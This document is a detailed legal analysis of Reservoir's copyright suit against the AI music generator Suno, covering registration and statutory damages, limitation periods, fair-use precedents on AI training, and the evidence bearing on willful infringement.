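Suno has the better argument under *Derek Andrew*. If it used the same songs to train versions 3, 4 and 5, the same company made the same kind of copy for the same purpose each time, and a court could easily call that a series.

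Reservoir might reply that each new model is a new product, and that Suno decided separately each time to include Reservoir's songs. The argument would be more convincing if Suno had stopped using unlicensed music at some point, but the labels dispute that it has, even for v6. If Suno discarded its old dataset, used only licensed music for a time and then began copying unlicensed songs again by a different method, the later copying would look less like a continuation of the earlier copying.

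Reservoir could also argue that a song generated for a user is a different kind of infringement from a training copy. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Southern Credentialing v. Hammond Surgical Hospital* (2020). It held that an owner who registers after the first infringement can't get statutory damages merely because the defendant later violated a different exclusive right. That decision doesn't bind a California court, and Reservoir could use the Ninth Circuit's phrase "of the same kind" to argue for a different result.

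Both possible rules have drawbacks. If each new model counted as a new infringement, a publisher could wait to register its songs until it learned that Suno had copied them, then seek statutory damages over the next version. Section 412 is meant to discourage that delay. But if later models counted as part of the original infringement, a company that copied a song before it was registered could train models on it for years without risking statutory damages for that song. It would still owe actual damages and profits, and a court could order it to stop.

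This dispute matters only for songs that someone registered after Suno first copied them. For the others, Reservoir doesn't need the clock to restart.

### How Reservoir's catalog is likely to fare

The famous songs in Reservoir's complaint should easily pass the test. An American song published before 1964 lost its copyright after 28 years unless someone registered a renewal, and the Copyright Office generally required an original registration as well. "In the Mood" dates from 1939 and "Ring of Fire" from the early 1960s. If these songs are still under copyright, someone registered them decades before Suno existed.

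Songs published from 1964 onward did not need a renewal application, so the fact that they are still under copyright is weaker evidence that they were registered. Publishers of hits had good reasons to register them anyway. Finger Eleven's "Paralyzer", one of the more recent songs that Rijo lists, came out in 2007, so its publisher had about fifteen years to register it before Suno was likely to have copied anything.

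The songs most at risk of not qualifying are those released since about 2022 and older, less successful songs that nobody registered until Reservoir prepared to sue. Even a prompt publisher may miss the three-month deadline for a new song if the songwriters haven't yet agreed on their shares. If the publisher missed the deadline, Suno could have copied the song before the Copyright Office received the application.

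A publisher could lose a far larger share of its claim than Reservoir if most of its music is new, or if it started registering its catalog only after the labels sued Suno in June 2024.

Old registrations may not cover everything in a song. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the copyright in an unpublished song registered under the 1909 copyright act covered only the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office. The plaintiffs might therefore not own a guitar part that is on the record but not in the sheet music. This shouldn't matter much for training, because when Suno copied a whole recording it also copied the melody and words in the sheet music. It could matter if Reservoir claims that one of Suno's generated songs copied a riff.

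### Mistakes in a registration

Many registrations contain errors, such as a wrong publication date or a missing co-writer. Suno could use such an error to argue that a song is not validly registered. If Suno succeeded, Reservoir would lose its right to statutory damages for that song and, if the song is a US work, its permission to sue over it.

Under Section 411(b), a certificate with an error still satisfies the registration requirement unless the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused the application had it known. Both conditions must be met, and the court must ask the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, about the second.

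The Supreme Court made the first condition harder to meet in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in a single application. The rules allowed this only if it had published all of them together, but it had reserved some for particular customers. A jury found that H&M had infringed one of the designs, but the Ninth Circuit held that Unicolors had known the relevant facts and that its ignorance of the law was no excuse. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that an honest mistake about either the law or the facts does not invalidate a registration, although a court can still infer that an applicant knew the law or deliberately avoided learning it.

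Reservoir acquired much of its catalog from other publishers, and it is hard to show what a clerk at one of them knew about copyright law in 1967. Suno will have a better chance of showing what the applicant knew with recent applications, especially any that Reservoir filed in a hurry before suing, because the people who wrote them can testify and their emails still exist.

### The three-year limit

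Section 507(b) sets a three-year limit on suing, which runs from the date a claim "accrued". Reservoir sued on October 21, 2026, so its claims must have accrued on or after October 21, 2023. Suno had probably copied a great many songs by then.

In the Ninth Circuit, a claim doesn't accrue until the owner knows or reasonably should know about the infringement. Under this discovery rule, an owner can sue over copying from more than three years ago if the owner could not reasonably have found out about it sooner, as Soocher (2004) explained in *Decision of Note*, an article on *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex*.

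Suno would have to argue that Reservoir should have known about the copying before October 21, 2023. Suno was then a little-known company with a test product, and it had not published a list of its training data. The labels didn't sue until June 2024, and Suno described its training data only in its answer to that suit. If either event gave Reservoir notice, it had until mid-2027 to sue. For part of its case, Gerencia relies on a still later date, alleging that Bright Data's role was not publicly known until 404 Media reported on Suno's leaked code on July 15, 2026.

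A court in New York has applied a discovery rule to AI training. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the *New York Times*'s claims against OpenAI over copying more than three years before the newspaper sued. OpenAI argued that the *Times* should have known about the copying from public reports, but Stein didn't think OpenAI had shown this at such an early stage.

If a claim is on time under the discovery rule, the owner can recover damages no matter how long ago the infringement happened. The Supreme Court held this by six votes to three in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024). Sherman Nealy, a Florida music producer, sued in 2018 over uses going back to 2008. He said that Warner Chappell had used his company's songs without a valid license while he was in prison. Warner Chappell argued that he could collect only for the three years before he sued. The Court disagreed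 because the statute limits the time for suing, not the period for which a successful owner can recover.

The majority assumed the discovery rule was correct without deciding whether it was. The three dissenters thought it almost certainly wasn't. If the Supreme Court abolished the rule, Reservoir could no longer sue over copies made before October 21, 2023, but it would probably keep most of its case by suing over the copies Suno made for later models. It would lose only the songs that Suno copied before that date and never infringed again.

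*Nealy* matters less for statutory damages than for profits, because an owner claiming statutory damages needs only one infringement of each work within the time limit, while each additional year an owner can include adds to a claim for profits.

A publisher can therefore be in time to sue over a song but too late to get statutory damages for it. Suppose Suno copied a song in June 2023, the publisher registered it in January 2024, and Suno copied it again in 2025. The 2025 copying starts a new three-year period, so the publisher can sue over it. But under *Derek Andrew*, the 2025 copying probably continues the infringement that began before registration, which would rule out statutory damages.

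## Fair use: whether any damages are owed

Statutory damages are a remedy for infringement, and under section 107 fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". If the court ruled that all of Suno's copying was fair use, Reservoir would lose both the $157.5 million in statutory damages and its alternative claim for actual damages and profits, even for songs that meet every registration and timing requirement. Only the two DMCA counts would remain.

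Suno has to prove its fair use defense. The judge makes the final decision, although a jury may have to settle disputed facts first. In the main AI cases so far, judges have ruled on the defense before trial.

### The four factors

Section 107 gives courts four factors to weigh, which the law firm Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) lists in its comparison of two early AI rulings:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and doesn't just replace the original.
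2. The nature of the work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. The amount of the work that the defendant used.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The second and third factors look bad for Suno, because songs are creative and Suno copied whole recordings. But defendants can win despite both. Google copied millions of entire books for its search engine, and the Second Circuit still found fair use in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015).

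Most of the argument will therefore be about purpose and market harm. Reservoir can cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) on the question of purpose. The foundation had licensed to a magazine Warhol's portrait of Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Supreme Court held that the portrait and the photograph served much the same purpose, illustrating stories about Prince, and that Warhol's new style wasn't enough to outweigh this. Reservoir will say that people listen to Suno's songs for the same reasons they listen to Reservoir's. Suno will say that it copied the songs to train a model, not for people to listen to.

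The answer on fair use may differ for each thing Suno did with a song. It downloaded a copy, may have kept it, trained models on it, and generated new songs for users.

### Downloading and keeping the songs

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books in a digital library that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought some of the books in print, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had downloaded others from pirate sites. According to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025, the company wanted to collect "all the books in the world" and keep them "forever".

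Alsup ruled separately on each use. He found that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic had paid for, and that training was also fair use. But he wrote that "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library" (quoted in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*). Anthropic therefore still faced a trial over how it got the books (Fortune, 2025), and it settled soon afterward.

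Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria took a different approach in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other case that Willkie examines. Thirteen authors had sued Meta, which had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria judged the downloads by their purpose, which was to train Meta's Llama models, and found them fair along with the training. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

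Suno's position is somewhere between buying books and pirating them. According to PayAuthors, Suno admitted in its answer to the labels' second suit that it used YT-DLP, a tool that saves YouTube audio and video as files, but denied that this was unlawful. Unlike a pirate library, YouTube has much music that record companies uploaded themselves, and anyone can listen for free. But permission to stream a song doesn't include permission to keep a copy, and Suno didn't pay for its files as Anthropic had paid for printed books.

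Under Alsup's approach, the result would depend heavily on what Suno did with the files. Suno describes its copying as a back-end process that the public never sees. If it kept the songs only for training, it has a better fair use argument than Anthropic had for keeping a permanent, general-purpose library. Under Chhabria's approach, the downloads would probably be fair use if the training was.

### Training

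Alsup called Anthropic's training "exceedingly transformative" (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models*). The plaintiffs objected that Claude could flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition, and he thought copyright doesn't protect authors from such competition.

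Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. No teacher can enable one person to produce competing works in such numbers and with so little effort. He considered three ways in which training could harm the market for a book:

- The model might reproduce the book. Llama could not produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even when their expert tried to make it.
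- The author might lose the fee for a training license. Chhabria didn't count this, because it is circular: an author is entitled to the fee only if the use isn't fair.
- The model might fill the market with works that compete with the book without copying it. He called this market dilution and thought it would often defeat a fair use defense.

Meta won because the plaintiffs had hardly argued market dilution and had no useful evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general, and future plaintiffs can see from his opinion what they need to prove.

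*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* had the opposite outcome. Ross's search engine for court opinions competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. It was the first appeals court to decide a case about AI training.

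Ross argued that its users saw only public court opinions, never the headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that were free to copy, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. The judge wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". The market factor also weighed against Ross, which was building a substitute for Westlaw.

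Much of this applies to Suno, which copied music to build a service that supplies music. It took whole songs, and it could have looked for licenses, as it says it did for v6. Reservoir also has an advantage that Thomson Reuters lacked, because songs are creative works. The headnotes were largely factual, so the second fair use factor slightly favored Ross.

But Ross's system only returned existing passages, while Suno generates new songs. Ross also advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Someone who asks Suno for a birthday song about their dog probably would not have played "Lush Life" instead. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost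 immediately.

Reactions to the ruling are divided. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The merger criticism matters little for Reservoir, because songwriters can express an idea such as heartbreak in many ways.

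Ross has said it intends to seek Supreme Court review, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). The Third Circuit gave it until November 3 to ask for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

### Market harm in music

Dilution may be easier to prove for music than for books. In July 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 50,000 in November 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Trade groups for the labels and publishers had cited the November figure in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. They argued that such tracks displace human music and take a share of the royalties that streaming services divide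 among rights holders.

The figures show how much AI music people upload, not how much they listen to, and people made some of it with other companies' software. Reservoir would need evidence that Suno's songs reduce what its own compositions earn. The fame of its songs may make that harder to prove. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from well-known authors, whose readers want their books in particular, but thought such books could keep newcomers from being noticed. Similarly, a generated folk song will not satisfy someone who wants to hear "Both Sides Now", though it might satisfy a café owner or video producer who just needs pleasant background music.

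Reservoir also argues that it lost license fees, and it cites Suno's existing deals as evidence of a market. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. But in *Ross*, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, did consider the effect on a potential market for AI training data, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Bibas rejected fair use in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which revised his own 2023 ruling.

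A working market weakens the circularity objection but doesn't eliminate it. Suno can also argue that its deals paid for more than training. Warner was suing Suno when the two companies made their deal, so part of the price was presumably for ending the lawsuit.

### Generated songs

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* provide little guidance on outputs that reproduce copyrighted works. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and in *Kadrey*, Llama barely reproduced the plaintiffs' books. If Suno generated a song with the melody and words of "Ring of Fire", it would have a much weaker fair use defense for that song than for training.

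Publishers are better placed than labels to make this claim. Under section 114(b), a new recording that merely imitates an old one does not infringe the old recording's copyright, however similar it sounds. The copyright in a composition has no such limit. But Reservoir would have to find an output that copied protected parts of each song, and it is unlikely to do so for all 1,050.

Suno might also argue that its users, not Suno, are responsible for what they generate. Anthropic makes that argument about song lyrics in the case closest to Reservoir's.

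### The lyrics case against Anthropic

Music publishers belonging to Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic in the same federal district over the lyrics to 499 songs. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic's training and outputs infringe and that neither is fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic responded in April with its own motion, arguing that training on the lyrics is fair use and that users cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

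At a hearing on October 21, Lee seemed open to the fair use defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling on fair use had been reported by early November. On November 4, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 other songs but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

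A win for the publishers against Anthropic would help Reservoir more than a loss would hurt it. Lyrics are a small part of Claude's training data, and people use Claude for many things besides writing songs, whereas Suno trained on music to make music. A judge could therefore reject Suno's defense even after finding Claude's training fair, and would have trouble accepting it after finding that training unfair.

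### What a divided ruling would cost Suno

If the court follows Alsup and holds that training was fair use but downloading the songs was not, Reservoir's maximum statutory damages would stay at $157.5 million, because Suno would still have made an unlawful copy of every song on the list.

The table assumes that all 1,050 songs qualify for statutory damages. The 40 songs in the second row are an invented example.

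| What the court finds unlawful | Songs infringed | Ordinary minimum | Maximum with willfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only outputs that copy 40 songs | 40 | $30,000 | $6 million |
| Only the downloads | 1,050 | $787,500 | $157.5 million |
| Downloads, training and outputs | 1,050 | $787,500 | $157.5 million |

If Suno's only wrong was failing to pay for a download of each song, at $1.29 each, Reservoir's actual damages on 1,050 songs would be at most about $1,350. Statutory damages let Reservoir ask for more than 100,000 times as much for the same downloads.

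Suno would still gain from a divided ruling. Reservoir would have more difficulty getting an order to destroy models that Suno had trained lawfully, and a jury might choose a lower award. Even a failed fair use defense could help Suno, because a reasonable belief that the copying was fair is evidence against willfulness.

### Copyright misuse

In its misuse defense against the labels, Suno alleges that they are trying to extend a monopoly over music. A court that accepts this defense will not enforce a copyright until its owner stops the misuse, so the defense, like fair use, could reduce the damages to zero.

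A copyright misuse defense is unlikely to succeed against Reservoir. Misuse usually involves an owner using its copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover, for example by making licensees promise not to develop a competing product. Suing over unlicensed copies is an ordinary use of a copyright. Reservoir is also much smaller than Universal or Sony, which makes it harder to portray as a monopolist.

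### What the labels' first case could settle

The first ruling on Suno's fair use defense will probably come in the labels' first suit, in Massachusetts. Initial expert reports are due on January 28, 2027, and motions to decide the case without a trial are due by June 22. PayAuthors reports that Suno expects the case to test both its fair use defense and the labels' dilution theory.

A decision could take much longer. In the lyrics case, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) gave a hearing date of July 15, but the hearing took place in October, seven months after the publishers filed the motion. A similar gap between filing and hearing would put the hearing on Suno's fair use defense in January 2028.

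If Suno wins in Massachusetts, Reservoir can still contest fair use in California, because it is not a party to the labels' case there. If Suno loses, Reservoir may be able to hold Suno to that ruling in California. The Supreme Court held in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) that a new plaintiff can sometimes prevent a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already litigated and lost.

Reservoir would need a final judgment on the same issue, so an earlier settlement would give it nothing to rely on. Suno would argue that the issue is different, since harm to the market for 560 recordings is not harm to the market for 1,050 compositions. That objection seems fair on the fourth factor but is less persuasive about the purpose of the training, because Suno copied the recordings and the compositions in the same files.

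On fair use, the judge in Reservoir's California case has to follow only the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court, and neither had ruled on AI training when the Third Circuit decided *Ross*. An appeal in the labels' case would go to the First Circuit, whose rulings don't bind California courts. The judge also doesn't have to follow Alsup, Chhabria or Lee, because district judges' rulings don't bind one another.

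## What makes infringement willful

If the court rejects Suno's fair use defense, $126 million of the $157.5 million will still depend on Reservoir proving that Suno infringed willfully. Reservoir has to prove that from what people at Suno knew and believed when they copied the songs, and very little of that is public yet.

### The standard

Congress never defined "willfully" in section 504(c), so courts have had to. The statute only adds a presumption of willfulness against infringers who register a website under false contact details. In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner must prove that the defendant was actually aware of the infringing activity, or that it acted with reckless disregard for the owner's rights or willful blindness to them. The usual civil standard of more likely than not applies.

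*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes definitions of willful blindness, recklessness and negligence from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case. The table adapts them to copyright, using invented facts about Suno.

| State of mind | Meaning | Invented example | Willful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The defendant knows that it is infringing | An executive writes that the copying is illegal and orders it anyway | Yes |
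| Willful blindness | The defendant thinks it is very probably infringing and takes steps to avoid finding out | An executive who suspects this tells staff not to ask a lawyer | Yes |
| Reckless disregard | The defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk that it is infringing, and goes ahead | Engineers warn that the songs probably need licenses, and nobody looks into it | Yes |
| Negligence | The defendant should have known of the risk but did not | The founders never think about copyright, though a careful company would have | No |

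Recklessness is enough to make copyright infringement willful, which makes Reservoir's task much easier because it doesn't have to prove that Suno knew it was breaking the law. Recklessness wasn't enough in *Global-Tech*, but that case was about liability for inducing someone else's patent infringement.

In *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule that willful infringement requires at least recklessness, not just negligence. Kraig Kast had hired a developer to rebuild his company's website, and the new site included three photographs that Jim Erickson had licensed to Wells Fargo. A jury found the infringement willful and awarded the maximum for each photograph. But the trial judge had told jurors they could find willfulness if Kast "should have known" about the infringement. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a negligence standard, threw out the finding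 and sent the question back to the trial court. In Reservoir's case, a similar error in the jury instructions could lead an appeals court to throw out a verdict of more than $100 million.

A copyright owner can prove recklessness without showing that anyone knew about the particular work. In *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017), a fabric company accused Urban of copying one of its fabric patterns on a dress. Urban's designers took ideas from a library of fabric samples and vintage clothes without trying to find out whether anyone owned the patterns. Urban argued that searching the Copyright Office's records for a pattern was impractical, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding of willfulness because a company can be reckless if its policy is not to investigate at all.

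This is probably Reservoir's most useful precedent. Finding out who publishes "Ring of Fire" is much easier than finding out who designed an old piece of fabric, and anyone collecting commercial recordings knows that most of them are under copyright. According to PayAuthors, Suno said in its answer to the labels' second suit that it lacks knowledge about who owns the 60,202 recordings. Defendants routinely plead this, but the plea won't help Suno on willfulness if Suno never tried to find out.

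The defendant did better in *VHT v. Zillow*. In 2019, four years before its decision on compilations, the Ninth Circuit held that the evidence did not support a jury's finding that Zillow had willfully infringed the photographs of homes. The suppliers of the photographs had promised in their agreements that Zillow had the necessary rights. Zillow misjudged how far those rights went, but its belief was reasonable. Suno had no such agreements when it built its early models, so it has to defend its belief that it didn't need permission, whereas Zillow believed it had permission.

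### Knowing about the copying and knowing that it infringes

Suno knew that it was copying music. If that were enough for willfulness, almost every AI company that lost on fair use would face the $150,000 maximum, because companies assemble training datasets deliberately. Reservoir could try to read the Ninth Circuit's phrase "actually aware of the infringing activity" as requiring only that Suno knew of the activity and that the activity turned out to be infringing.

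That reading doesn't fit the court's other decisions. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit said that a defendant that keeps using a work after the owner complains isn't infringing willfully if it reasonably and in good faith believes that it is not infringing. Such a defendant knows what it is copying and that the owner considers the copying illegal. Reservoir therefore has to prove that Suno knew its copying was infringement, or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was.

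Some of the musicians suing Suno have described its statements about training data as an admission of willful infringement. Suno has admitted copying but denied infringement, which the musicians still have to prove.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court could have addressed this distinction in March 2026, in a case against the internet provider Cox, but decided the case on another ground. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers sharing music. Cox had a 13-strike policy. Ochoa recounts that over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement, found that it had acted willfully, and awarded $1 billion.

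The trial judge told the jurors they could find willfulness if Cox knew its subscribers were infringing. Cox objected that a company can know its customers are breaking the law and still honestly believe that serving them is legal. It argued in the second of its two questions to the U.S. Supreme Court that willfulness requires proof that a defendant knew or recklessly disregarded "a high risk that its own conduct was illegal".

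The justices unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox, but on the first question, which was about liability. Under the new rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company that provides a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. The copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored the service to infringement. Cox had done neither. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting owners to these two kinds of proof.

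Since the Court found Cox not liable, it didn't need to decide whether Cox had been willful. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* quotes a passage in which Justice Clarence Thomas mentions the Fourth Circuit's view that Cox "was a willful infringer itself" because it served known infringers. Thomas didn't say what the correct standard for willfulness was. Ochoa infers that merely knowing about someone else's infringement will no longer make a contributory infringer willful. That seems right, and the question should now come up less often, because a copyright owner who can prove that a company intended its users to infringe will usually have proved willfulness too.

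*Cox* does little to reduce Reservoir's $157.5 million claim, which rests on copies that Suno made itself. It could matter for songs that Suno's users generate. If a user gets Suno to reproduce "Both Sides Now" and the court decides that the user made the copy, Reservoir would have to show that Suno induced the copying or built a service tailored to it. Tailoring would be hard to show because Suno can generate any number of songs that copy nothing protected.

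The ruling also helps explain how Round Hill framed its later-dropped claim against Bright Data. Round Hill alleged that Bright Data's services to Suno "are only good for copyright infringement", according to Music Business Worldwide, and asked for $75 million for 500 works. Bright Data's proxies have many other uses, so Round Hill would have had trouble proving that allegation.

### Suno's account of its training data

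Reservoir's strongest evidence so far is Suno's statement, in its August 2024 answer to the labels' first suit, that it trained on essentially all good-quality music files on the open internet. Anyone collecting music on that scale must know that much of it is copyrighted. From the statement, Suno also seems to have chosen files by sound quality and availability, without trying to exclude music that needed a license, and Urban Outfitters lost on similar facts.

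Suno can reply that it had no reason to sort songs by ownership if it believed that training on any of them was fair use. It can also point out that it made the statement in a lawsuit, so the statement is better evidence of what Suno did than of what anyone there thought in 2022 or 2023.

Suno also claims in the same sentence that it respected paywalls and passwords. If true, this helps Suno, because it suggests the company was trying to stay within some limits. But Reservoir alleges that Suno used Bright Data's tools to get past logins, paywalls and bot defenses, as PayAuthors reports. If Reservoir proves this, the sentence would become some of the worst evidence against Suno, since jurors could conclude that the company knew the limits, crossed them and then misdescribed its conduct to a court. However, Suno's lawyers wrote the answer, and they may have relied on engineers who didn't think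 of YouTube's technical protections as a paywall.

The labels also accuse Suno of hiding what it had done. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, said in a statement quoted by Law360 that Suno and its rival Udio had spent months trying to conceal facts that they acknowledged "only when forced by a lawsuit". Concealment can be evidence that a company knew it was doing wrong. But AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret, such as preventing competitors from copying it.

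### The leaked code

*Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that Reservoir's complaint describes a workflow in Suno's leaked source code that saved 2,057,486 artist records from YouTube Music. Suno would have had to build such a workflow deliberately. Together with Suno's alleged use of proxies, it suggests that the company expected YouTube to block the collection if it noticed.

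YouTube's terms of service are separate from songwriters' copyrights, so Suno's engineers could have known they were breaking the terms and still thought that copyright law allowed them to train on what they took. Reservoir would say that people who are confident they are acting lawfully don't usually go to such lengths to avoid detection. Suno could answer that scrapers routinely use proxies, even to collect weather reports and airline prices.

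Since a hacker obtained the code, Suno will probably dispute whether the leaked files are authentic and complete. Reservoir can avoid that dispute by demanding the code from Suno in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The leak is mainly useful for working out what to request. Comments in the code, records of who changed it and messages between the engineers could reveal far more about Suno's state of mind than the code itself.

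When the labels first tried to add a claim about Suno's downloads from YouTube, Suno argued that the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports. The argument concerns a DMCA provision, but Suno could also use it to show that it had a legal theory for what it was doing.

### "Infringe now"

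Reservoir alleges that Suno's business model was to "infringe now, make billions by being the first mover" and then settle cheaply. Reservoir says this was "admittedly" Suno's model, but Suno isn't publicly known to have said anything like that, so for now this is Reservoir's interpretation of the facts.

The strategy would have made financial sense, since $157.5 million is less than 3 percent of Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. But if Suno had sincerely expected to win on fair use, it would also have trained without licenses, grown quickly and settled some lawsuits to avoid the cost of fighting them. Reservoir needs evidence that distinguishes the two explanations, such as a budget that set aside money for settlements because someone expected Suno to lose.

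The closest public evidence is a remark by Antonio Rodriguez of Matrix Partners, one of Suno's earliest investors. He told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that lawsuits from the labels were "the risk we had to underwrite when we invested in the company". He also said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with label deals, because he thought it needed to make the product "without the constraints". Poseidon Wave Media quotes him in its complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide, and the labels quoted him in their first complaint. It isn't clear whether Reservoir's complaint quotes him, but Reservoir can still use the remark at trial if the judge admits it.

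The remark shows that one investor foresaw lawsuits, which were easy to predict because the labels have sued over most new ways of copying music. A company can expect to be sued and still expect to win. Rodriguez was also speaking for himself, and a judge might exclude the interview as hearsay unless Reservoir shows that he was speaking on Suno's behalf. Reservoir might get more useful evidence by questioning him under oath about what Suno's founders told him before he invested.

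### The licenses with Warner, BMG and Believe

Reservoir cites these deals mainly to show that a market for training licenses exists. It could also argue that the infringement was willful because Suno knew how to ask for permission and chose not to.

Suno and Warner made their deal in November 2025, more than two years after Suno launched its first test version, so the deal is hard to use as evidence that earlier infringement was willful. A company that buys licenses in 2025 may have changed its mind about the law, or may just want to avoid further legal fees.

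Suno could also try to exclude the deals from evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally bars a party from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid, and Warner was suing Suno when they made their deal. Rule 407 bars evidence of later precautions as proof of culpable conduct, and Suno could call its switch to licensed music a precaution. Reservoir would reply that a license is an ordinary business deal, at least when it didn't settle a lawsuit.

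A similar dispute arose in the labels' first suit, where Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson refused in April 2026 to make Suno give Universal and Sony its settlement agreement with Warner. He called the agreement's relevance "marginal". The two companies objected that the agreement also covers future business and reflects how much Suno values music for training. Levenson's ruling didn't decide what evidence a jury could hear, but it suggests that Reservoir shouldn't rely too heavily on the deals.

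### A mistaken belief in fair use

Suno's main answer to this evidence will be that it believed its copying was fair use. That belief can defeat willfulness even if it was wrong, but it must have been sincere and reasonable. A founder who privately thought the training was illegal can't rely on a respectable argument that a lawyer came up with later. A sincere belief isn't enough either if any sensible person would have seen that it was wrong.

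Two older cases reached opposite results on willfulness. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop photocopied parts of books for university courses and refused to pay the publishers. The Sixth Circuit rejected its fair use defense but set aside the finding of willfulness, because fair use law was so unsettled that it was not unreasonable for the shop to believe its copying was fair use. In *UMG Recordings v. MP3.com* (2000), a company copied tens of thousands of CDs so that customers could stream albums they already owned. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected its fair use defense and later found that it had infringed willfully.

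Suno's position on training seems closer to the copy shop's than to MP3.com's. MP3.com gave its customers the same recordings it had copied, while Suno generates new songs. Alsup and Chhabria both concluded that training on books was fair use, so a reasonable person could probably have thought the same about music. Chhabria's warning about market dilution weakens that argument for a company whose product competes with the music it copied, but probably doesn't make it unreasonable.

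However, the belief has to cover the particular act that infringed. If the court follows Alsup and finds only the downloads unlawful, Suno will have to show that it reasonably believed it could download the songs, and a belief that it could train on them wouldn't be enough. That ruling would do the least damage to Suno's business, but it could leave Suno with its weakest defense to willfulness.

### Proving what Suno believed

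Documents from before the lawsuits would be Suno's most persuasive evidence that any infringement wasn't willful. If Suno got a careful legal opinion in 2022 and followed it, Reservoir would have a hard time proving recklessness. Rules barring engineers from pirate sites or paid services would also help, if Suno had them and its engineers obeyed them.

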